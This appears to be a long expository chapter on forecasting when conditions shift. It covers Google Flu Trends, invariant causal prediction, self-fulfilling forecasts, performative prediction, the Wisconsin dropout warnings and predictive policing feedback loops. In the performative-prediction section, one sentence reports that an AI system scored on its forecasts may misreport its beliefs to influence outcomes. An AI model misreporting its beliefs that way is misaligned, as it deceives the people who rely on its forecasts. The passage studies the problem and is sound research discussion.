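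Friedman's standard is broader than accurate forecasting, though. He wanted economics to predict "the consequences of any change in circumstances", and he noted that every policy conclusion rests on a prediction about the consequences of doing one thing rather than another. The regression of output on inflation fails that standard. In the late 1960s, Friedman was one of the first economists to argue that the trade-off would disappear once people expected higher inflation. But he derived that prediction from a theory of how people behave, at a time when the trade-off still fitted the data fairly well.

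### Google Flu Trends

Conditions can also change without a change in government policy. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Google could publish its estimates almost immediately, one or two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came out.

Google's engineers took 50 million common search queries and tested how well each one alone matched the CDC's weekly figures for nine regions. They kept the 45 that worked best together and fitted the equation

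log[I / (1 − I)] = a + b log[Q / (1 − Q)]

where I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. The fit to data from 2003 to 2007 was good, with an average correlation of 0.90 across the regions, and the model also did well on holdout data from the following flu season. A warning sign was that searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter, ranked among the top 100 queries. The engineers left them out, but other queries may have been less obvious proxies for winter.

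Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the estimates with ten years of official data. In the original model, the national R² fell from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 in use, and in New York it fell from 0.89 to 0.03. They also measured the size of each epidemic by adding up the illness above the normal seasonal level:

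| US epidemic | Google's model | Google's estimate as a share of the official size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, spring 2009 | Original | 3% | 0.91 |
| Swine flu, autumn 2009 | Revised | 74% | 0.98 |
| Winter 2012/13 | Revised | 268% | 0.90 |

The R² values are high because they measure only how closely the relationship between the two series fits a straight line, whatever its slope. Google's original model missed almost all of the spring wave, but its estimates still rose and fell slightly with the official figures.

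The two large failures may have different causes. The spring wave came outside the usual flu season, so a model that had partly learned to detect winter would have failed. People may also search differently during a pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google then revised the model using data from the start of the pandemic. The revised model retrospectively captured 94% of the spring wave, but Google had used data from that wave to fit it.

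*Social media*, a review of new tools for tracking outbreaks, attributes the later overestimates to news coverage, which made healthy people search for flu, and to the difficulty of telling flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. News coverage probably contributed in the winter of 2012/13, but Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and the system had handled earlier flu scares. Another explanation is that Google changed its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in early 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could have led more people to search for flu even if no more of them had it. Searches about flu treatments did rise and fall with Google's errors, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Google never published the 45 queries. Olson and colleagues add that the age of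 patients and the timing of outbreaks differed from those in the fitting data.

In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue that critics were too harsh. Most critics had compared Google's estimates with final CDC figures, which were not available at the time. The CDC's first figures for each week were based on incomplete reports and also contained errors. Even so, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was more than 30 times that of the CDC's first figures in 2012/13, and 2.5 times in the other seasons combined.

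After Google had closed the service in 2015, Kandula and Shaman corrected its estimates with a random forest that used both sources' figures from recent weeks. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13, and made the estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures. Adding the corrected estimates to a forecasting model also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in most regions. Like the intercept changes that Lucas described, the correction repairs the forecast without identifying what went wrong. That may be enough for a hospital planning next week's staffing.

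### Looking for relations that stay the same

Changing conditions can also provide evidence about causes. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen (2016) developed invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in several environments, such as different schools, countries or periods. It tests every set of predictors and keeps the sets for which the coefficients and the spread of the errors are stable across environments. It then reports only the predictors that appear in every set it kept.

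Suppose that reading, R, raises a pupil's test score, Y, so that Y = R + ε. Teachers award merit points, Z, for good scores, but somewhat arbitrarily, so that Z = Y + η. Both ε and η have variance 1. Reading has variance 1 in school A and 4 in school B, and all averages are zero.

| Predictors | Best forecast in A (error variance) | Best forecast in B (error variance) | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
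| None | 0 (2) | 0 (5) | No |
| Reading | R (1) | R (1) | Yes |
| Merit points | 0.67Z (0.67) | 0.83Z (0.83) | No |
| Both | 0.5R + 0.5Z (0.5) | 0.5R + 0.5Z (0.5) | Yes |

Merit points alone forecast better than reading alone in both schools, although they are an effect of the score. But reading is the only predictor that appears in both stable sets, so the method selects reading. The regression on both predictors is the most accurate in these two schools but could fail badly in a third. If school C had the same spread of reading and merit points as school A but awarded the points at random, the regression on both would have an error variance of 2, no better than guessing the average, while the forecast from reading alone would still have an error variance of 1.

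Peters and colleagues prove that, with a probability the researcher chooses, such as 95%, every predictor the method reports is a direct cause. The proof assumes that the environments do not affect the outcome directly and that no unmeasured variable affects both the outcome and its causes. If the schools hardly differ, many sets of predictors will look stable, and the method may report nothing. It also would not report tutoring that raises final grades only through a measured mid-year grade, because it is designed to identify direct causes.

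The method also depends on which environments the researcher has seen. An economist with data from two countries that average 2% inflation would find the same relation, output gap = 2 × inflation − 4, in each. Only after adding a country that averages 5% would the economist see that the intercept depends on expectations. Haavelmo made a similar distinction between a relation that has held so far and one that would hold under changes nobody has observed.

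In practice, models restricted to causal predictors have not been more accurate under new conditions. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from different places or groups. Models that used every available variable were more accurate than models that used only likely causes, on new groups as well as familiar ones. The researchers had to judge which variables were causes, and may have missed some. But the result suggests that in many ordinary shifts, proxies still predict well enough to be worth using. A shift like the one in school C, which breaks the link between a proxy and the outcome, may be uncommon unless somebody intervenes.

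### When good decisions require a causal model

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, researchers at Google DeepMind, proved in 2024 that any decision-maker who makes near-optimal decisions across a rich enough set of such shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the payoff. The closer the decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be. If the decisions were always optimal, an observer could use them to recover the causal diagram and its probabilities exactly.

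The proof shows how to extract the model from the decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 2 and is worth 10 if it rains, so it pays to carry one when the chance of rain is above 20%. A walker learns that a prankster has set the barometer's needle to "storm" by hand, and that a plane will, with probability q, seed the clouds and make rain certain. An observer varies q and finds that the walker starts carrying the umbrella when q passes about 11%. If r is the chance of rain without the plane, then q + (1 − q)r = 20% at that point, so r is about 10%. The observer has inferred r, which is the causal quantity P(rain | do(needle = storm)), from the walker's choices. A walker who believed the needle would have carried the umbrella even at q = 0.

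The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The shifts must include interventions on every variable that affects the payoff, and random mixtures of those interventions, and the decision-maker must know which shift has occurred. The best decision must also depend on the circumstances. If carrying an umbrella were always best, for example, a person could make the right choice without knowing anything about rain. Even under these assumptions, the theorem has exceptions, but they require exact coincidences in the probabilities.

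Most forecasting does not meet these conditions. A model that is accurate in one stable setting, or across a few mild shifts, need not contain any causal knowledge. Even if a network does contain a causal model, the theorem does not imply that anyone could easily read it. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not change any of the other variables that affect the payoff. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition, but a government's decision to raise inflation does not, because it changes what people expect, and their expectations affect output.

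## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Published forecasts, like governments, can change what people expect. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that this makes economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later research, he thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He believed the problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

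In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, Ludwig von Mises gives the example of a boom that is forecast in May to last until December. People who hear the forecast will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early. A forecaster who foresees this could announce November instead, but then people would sell before November. Since every correction seemed to require another, it looked as if no published forecast could be right.

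### How a published forecast can come true

In 1954 two papers showed that this reasoning does not rule out a correct forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1. The response function R gives the outcome that each forecast causes:

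y = R(ŷ)

A forecast ŷ comes true if it equals the outcome it causes, R(ŷ). When forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. At ŷ = 0 the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is R(0), which cannot be negative. At ŷ = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

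Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a share ŷ of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, and the share who actually do is 0.1 + 0.8ŷ. A forecast of 0.5 comes true exactly, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the forecast were 0, only 0.1 of depositors would withdraw, so the forecast of 0.5 causes four-fifths of the withdrawals. Someone who judged the newspaper by its accuracy might conclude that it had detected a serious weakness in the bank. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that self-fulfilling expectations can confirm a false prediction and self-defeating ones can falsify a correct prediction.

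Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating. Suppose an app forecasts that a share ŷ of drivers will take a bypass, and the actual share is 1.25 − 1.5ŷ, kept within the range from 0 to 1. The higher the forecast, the fewer drivers take the bypass. A forecast of 0.5 comes true here as well.

A forecaster who does not know R might simply use each outcome as the next forecast:

| Round | Forecast of withdrawals | Forecast of bypass use |
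|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.838 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.336 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.369 | 0 |

The newspaper's forecast gets closer to 0.5 each time, because every round reduces the remaining distance by a fifth. The app overshoots by more each time until its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists, so Morgenstern's endless corrections can happen even when one is available. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965), a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, stressed that the theorem doesn't rely on a series of corrected forecasts settling down, as Buck thought it did.

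### What the 1954 theorem requires

A forecaster has to know R to publish the correct forecast on the first attempt. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If depositors reacted half as strongly, so that R(ŷ) = 0.1 + 0.4ŷ, the correct forecast would be about 0.17, and a forecast of 0.5 would lead to withdrawals of only 0.3. Knowing R is causal knowledge, because R describes what happens when someone sets the forecast to a given value. A newspaper that has published 0.5 every year has observed R only at 0.5.

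More than one forecast can also be correct. If R(ŷ) = 3ŷ² − 2ŷ³, depositors react weakly to very low or very high forecasts and strongly to those in between, and forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would each come true if published. A newspaper that knew this could decide whether the bank survived without publishing a wrong forecast. Palacio-Vera finds that when people do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible.

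The assumption of continuity is more controversial. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. He is right about a single person who hears a yes-or-no forecast and always does the opposite. But the online essay *Fixed points and free will* argues that if the forecast states a probability, and the person's probability of acting varies continuously with it, some forecast will be correct. Similarly, if 1,000 people change their minds at different forecast values, the share who act moves in steps of 0.001, and some forecast will be right to within 0.001.

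If everybody reacts at the same point, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a school tutors a whole year group whenever the forecast pass rate is below 50%, and everyone passes with tutoring but nobody passes without it. A forecast below 50% then leads to a pass rate of 100%, and any other forecast leads to a pass rate of 0%.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. So although the 1954 theorem refutes Morgenstern's claim that correct forecasts are always impossible, it doesn't show that they are usually possible.

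### Models that shape their own data

The 1954 papers considered a single public forecast. Modern predictive models make separate forecasts for many people, and using those forecasts can change people's recorded characteristics as well as their outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework for this. The name comes from philosophers' term for utterances such as "I promise", which perform an action rather than describe one. A prediction is performative if it causally influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

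Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data that will appear once people use that model. In Pearl's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of the data under do(θ). Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data from distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

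A model θ* is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ

Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model.

The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Their equations can also describe a bank that lends equally often to people with and without a steady job. If the bank forecast a 50% chance of repayment for everyone and set its terms based on that forecast, 70% of those with a steady job and 30% of the others would repay. For every 10 points the bank adds to a person's forecast, it offers better terms and the chance of repayment rises by 2 points. Lowering the forecast worsens the terms and reduces the chance of repayment at the same rate. The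 bank's model forecasts 0.5 + θ for people with a steady job and 0.5 − θ for the others.

| Model | Forecast and actual repayment, steady job | Forecast and actual repayment, no steady job | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before the bank used forecasts, θ = 0.2 | 70%, 74% | 30%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.33 | 83%, 77% | 17%, 23% | 0.183 |

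Repeatedly retraining the first model moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. The stable model's probabilities are exactly right. The optimal model's forecasts are too extreme in both directions, but it has the lowest error because those forecasts make people's behaviour easier to predict. Squared error normally rewards a forecaster for reporting honest probabilities, but this is no longer guaranteed when the report affects the outcome. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes the same problem for an AI system scored on its forecasts. The system may misreport its beliefs even when an honest forecast would come true.

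### What the data at a stable point conceal

A bank that uses the stable model cannot tell from its own records that the optimal model would do better. In those records, 75% of people with a steady job and 25% of the others repay. On this data, the optimal model has an average squared error of 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the stable one. The comparison is misleading because the records show how people repay on the terms that the stable model led to, and the optimal model would lead to different terms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

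This makes optimality much harder to check than stability. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data from its own use. To check whether it is optimal, a researcher has to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

The bank cannot even tell from its records whether its forecasts affect repayment. The records would look the same if 75% of people with a steady job, and 25% of the others, repaid regardless of their forecast. Everyone with a steady job gets the same forecast, so the bank cannot separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the job. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that randomly varying the forecasts can solve this problem. Among people with a steady job who were randomly given a forecast of 50% and the matching terms,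 70% would repay if forecasts affect repayment as described above, and 75% would repay if forecasts have no effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also proposes to detect performativity by intervening on predictions.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. This difference is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two quantities describe the error as a function of the parameters. The strong convexity, γ, is the lowest rate at which the slope of that function rises with distance from its minimum. The smoothness, β, is the most the slope can change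 when a case or the parameters move by one unit.

The condition works because it ensures that each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. If two models are a distance d apart and each is retrained on the data that its own use produces, the two datasets differ by at most εd. At the second retrained model, the slope of the average error is zero on the second dataset, so it is at most βεd on the first. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, this distance is smaller than d, so there is only one stable model and retraining always approaches it. After k rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance.

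For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The depositors' sensitivity is 0.8, and ten rounds shrink the gap between the newspaper's forecast and the stable forecast from 0.5 to about 0.05. The drivers' sensitivity is 1.5, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low, provided the error is strongly convex and cannot change too sharply with the data. A bank whose forecasts hardly affect borrowers would therefore lose little by aiming for a stable model instead of an optimal one.

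### Learning and steering

There are two ways for a new model to achieve a low performative risk. If φ is the model currently in use, the performative risk of a new model θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures the new model's error on people as they behave now, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing it "learning". The bracket measures how much the error changes because the new model changes people's behaviour, and they call reducing it "steering". A video platform can learn which viewers like chess, or it can show people chess videos until more of them like chess. Both would make its recommendations more accurate.

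If the bank replaces its stable model with the optimal one, the first term is 0.194 and the bracket is −0.011. The new model fits current borrowers worse, but steering more than offsets this. It is the most accurate model once in use, and it also causes the most defaults among people without a steady job. Only 23% of them repay, compared with 25% under the stable model and 30% on neutral terms.

*Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how far a firm could steer the people who use its service:

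P = max over f of (1/n) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f is any action the firm could take, such as changing its ranking algorithm, and n is the number of users. For each user u, z(u) is their data now, z_f(u) is what their data would be after the action, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. Suppose a platform could change its home page in two ways. The first would lead every viewer to watch 5 more minutes of news a day, and the second would lead half of them to watch 20 minutes more and the other half 20 minutes less. The platform's performative power is 20 minutes, even though the second change would leave average viewing the same and the platform may never make that change.

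Researchers can put a lower limit on a firm's performative power by estimating the effect of any one of its actions. In a simple theoretical model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, this power is greatest for a monopoly, rises when the firm can personalise its predictions, and falls when people have alternatives, reaching zero when two competing firms offer identical services. A firm without performative power can learn to predict people's behaviour but can't steer it. Whether steering is harmful depends on what the firm steers people towards, which performative power doesn't measure.

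### Goodhart's law and gaming

Performativity is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Sometimes both apply. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. If nobody reads the books, the number becomes a worse guide to the student's ability.

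Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performativity does not require anyone to manipulate a measure. Drivers who avoid a bypass because an app predicts congestion are not trying to influence the app. Performativity can make a forecast more accurate, as when predicting a bank run helps cause one. Goodhart's law also covers measures that forecast nothing, such as a hospital's waiting-time target. The Lucas critique concerns how people respond to a policy, whether or not anyone publishes a forecast.

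Researchers study deliberate gaming under the name strategic classification. A person whose true characteristics are x presents the characteristics x′ that maximise

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

where u is the benefit of presenting x′ to model θ and c is the cost of changing from x to x′. Suppose that a university's model makes each book worth θ to an applicant's family, and that buying b books costs b²/(2k). The best choice is then b = kθ, so with θ = 2 and k = 10 a family buys 20 books. If every family did the same, the university could subtract 20 from each count and predict as well as before. Its predictions get worse if k varies, because the counts then partly reflect how easily each family can buy books.

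In the standard version of this model, gaming changes people's characteristics but not their outcomes. The reverse happens when a school gives extra help to pupils who are predicted to fail. Their past records stay the same, but more of them pass. People can also respond to a model by actually improving. If the university's model used applicants' reading time, and reading improved performance, some applicants would read more and do better. A model based on causes is therefore more likely to encourage useful changes than one based on proxies.

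### Stronger, slower and less predictable responses

The convergence theorem assumes that people respond weakly and smoothly to the model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model, even approximately, is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, a problem with no known efficient method. This is true even with squared error and a linear response. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters. The traffic app needs only one number, which its operators could find by publishing a forecast, checking whether the outcome was higher or lower, and repeatedly halving the range.

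Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They use no-regret methods, whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A random choice among all the models such a method has produced becomes stable over time, however people respond. The result also holds when several forecasters influence the same data, and when responses depend on every model used so far.

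The school that tutors pupils when it expects a low pass rate shows how little this guarantees. If it refits its forecast to the latest year alone, the forecast alternates between 0% and 100%. If it starts from 40% and then uses the average of all previous years, its forecasts are 40%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. They settle at or just below 50%, while the pass rate keeps switching between 0% and 100%. A random choice among these forecasts is close to stable, because no single forecast would have done much better on the same results. Yet after the first few years, every forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points.

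*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to searching for an equilibrium at all and recommends that institutions engage continuously instead. The objection has some force, because the bank's stable model lowers repayment among people without a steady job, and the bank would find no reason in its data to change the model.

Other assumptions concern what people know and how fast they react. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that people respond to a model's exact parameters, since most see only its predictions. Some newer frameworks therefore let the response depend only on those predictions. Others allow for gradual change. Drivers may adapt to a new app within hours, but loan applicants may need years to learn what a bank rewards, and a model designed for their eventual behaviour may do badly in the meantime. Kehrenberg and colleagues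 know of no study that has built a distribution map by putting a series of models into use and recording the data each one produced. Experiments in this field usually rely on simulated responses.

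## Field evidence on forecasts put to use

Nobody has recorded how people respond to a whole series of models, but researchers have measured the effects of some forecasts after people began to use them. One of the longest records comes from Wisconsin, where the state education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about pupils in grades 5 to 8, their schools and their districts to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Staff saw the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

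### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the forecasts for about 215,000 pupils with their actual outcomes. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUC of 0.80 looks far better than the scores in the Fragile Families Challenge, partly because it is a different measure. About 11% of pupils were labelled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk, so by a rough calculation the labels explain only about 12% of the variance in who graduates on time.

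The estimates were also too pessimistic, especially for white pupils. About 80% of white pupils given a 35% chance of graduating did graduate, roughly the same rate as for non-white pupils given a 60% chance. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils at equal risk. Effective help prompted by the warnings would make the estimates look too pessimistic, but it could hardly explain a 45-point gap between predicted and actual graduation rates.

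Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels by comparing pupils just on either side of each cut-off. Pupils scoring just below the cut-off of about 75.5% got the high-risk label, and those just above it got the moderate one. The two groups should otherwise be almost identical. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimate for the moderate label compared with the low one was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all.

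These estimates apply only to pupils near a cut-off, and they measure the effect of the labels rather than of the whole system. If counsellors gave the same help to everyone near a cut-off, the labels would have no effect even if the list was useful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that the department did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what they did, so even a clear effect would not have shown which kind of help worked.

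Randomised trials of similar systems have been short. In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 students, to adopt one. After a year, fewer students were chronically absent in those schools than in the rest. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on other outcomes, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also reports a reduction in course failure. Neither reports an effect on graduation, which a one-year trial could hardly have measured.

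### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual forecasts. They fitted one model to all the data and another only to school and district data, such as size, spending and average test scores. On about 40,000 pupils held out from the fitting, they compared the 11% that each model ranked as most at risk. Of the pupils chosen by the model with all the data, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those chosen by the model with only school and district data.

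They argue that this difference hardly matters for targeting. If some form of help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates. School-level data are also cheaper to collect, and they suit remedies that apply to a whole school, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

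The argument assumes that the help has the same effect in both groups. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate to finish school. It would then produce about 49 more graduates per 1,000 pupils in the first group and 40 in the second. The second group could also benefit more, since its pupils had better test scores and attendance and may have been easier to help. Choosing between the two models therefore requires evidence about who responds to help, which the models' accuracy does not provide.

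School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils at good schools. About 10% of the test pupils fell outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. School-level targeting works as well as it does because Wisconsin is highly segregated, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same elsewhere.

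### Predictive policing in simulation

The Wisconsin system could at least check its forecasts against graduation records, which do not depend on whom a school chose to watch. Police forecasts often lack such a check. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied an algorithm published by the company PredPol. It estimates the crime rate in each small area n at time t as

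λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μₙ is the area's usual rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase fades at rate ω. The algorithm uses no information about race or income.

Lum and Isaac gave a predictive policing algorithm drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. The police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income districts as elsewhere. Using a national health survey and a simulated population of the city, Lum and Isaac estimated that drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts concentrated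 increasingly on the same places.

The Markup (2021) notes that no police force used these forecasts. PredPol told Mic that it did not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) explains that the simulation assumed people commit drug crimes where they live. The simulation is good evidence that the algorithm reproduces uneven records, but it does not show what happened in any city.

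Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, then put it back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. Let b be neighbourhood B's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each neighbourhood. B's expected share of newly added balls is

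bλ_B / [(1 − b)λ_A + bλ_B]

If the chances are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts evenly divided, B's share of new balls is 52.4%, which is its true share of the crime. But once B has 80% of the balls in the urn, it gets 81.5% of the new ones. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so B eventually gets all the patrols. If the two chances are equal, the final split depends on the starting balls and luck.

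Crimes reported by residents greatly weaken this effect, because people report them regardless of where police patrol. In the same example, if reported crimes count as much as those found on patrol, B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols instead of 100%. Ensign and colleagues stress that this assumes residents' reports reflect true crime rates and do not depend on patrols. They also propose a correction for crimes found on patrol. If police visit A 90% of the time and B 10%, they would discard 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those in B. A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B, which restores the true ratio.

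### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

A field trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. The map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random each day, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the police learn about mostly from victims.

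Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested between days when the algorithm picked the mapped areas and the comparison days. Arrests inside the mapped areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but many more crimes also occurred in the areas it picked, so arrests per crime were about the same or lower. Brantingham and Mohler were founders and directors of PredPol.

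At average levels of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' did. The amount of crime that occurs in the mapped areas measures a forecast's accuracy, but preventing that crime depends on how offenders react to police.

The trial does not contradict the Oakland simulation. It used different crimes, and it compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had biases of their own. Because the maps alternated within each division, the algorithm and the analysts drew on the same growing history of crime reports. A feedback loop that built up over months would have affected both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

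### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasts reach a much larger audience than police maps and are easy to misunderstand. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning. Both figures come from the same forecast, but the 84% makes the race sound nearly over.

In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that people shown a probability of winning were more certain of the result than people shown the expected vote share, and that many confused the two. In a game where voting cost money, people voted less often when the forecast made one side's victory look more likely. In survey data from 2016, Americans who expected a decisive result were also less likely to report voting, but they may have differed from other Americans in other ways.

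Evidence from real elections is mixed on whether expectations about the result affect turnout. In *One in a Million* (2020), Alan Gerber and colleagues showed voters polls that suggested either a close or a lopsided race for governor. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but had no detectable effect on whether they voted, and a larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. Yet Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) found that turnout in some French overseas territories was about 11 percentage points lower when residents voted after hearing exit polls from mainland France. Those exit polls left voters less doubt about the result than a forecast would.

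To overturn the 52% forecast, nearly 8% of the leader's supporters would have to stay home because of it while all of the rival's supporters voted. That is a large effect for one forecast, though a much smaller effect could change the result of a closer race. Even a clear effect on turnout would not show that the forecaster understood why people preferred one candidate.

### Option prices that moved towards a formula

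Traders can act on a forecast more directly than voters can. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price K at a later date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value. With an interest rate of zero, it is

C = S × N(d₁) − K × N(d₂)

d₁ = ln(S/K) / (σ√T) + σ√T/2, and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

where S is the share price, T the time left in years, σ the share's volatility and N(d) the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. If S and K are both 100, volatility is 20% and a year remains, the option is worth 7.97. A trader who trusts the formula and sees the option selling for 9 will sell it, which pushes its price down towards 7.97.

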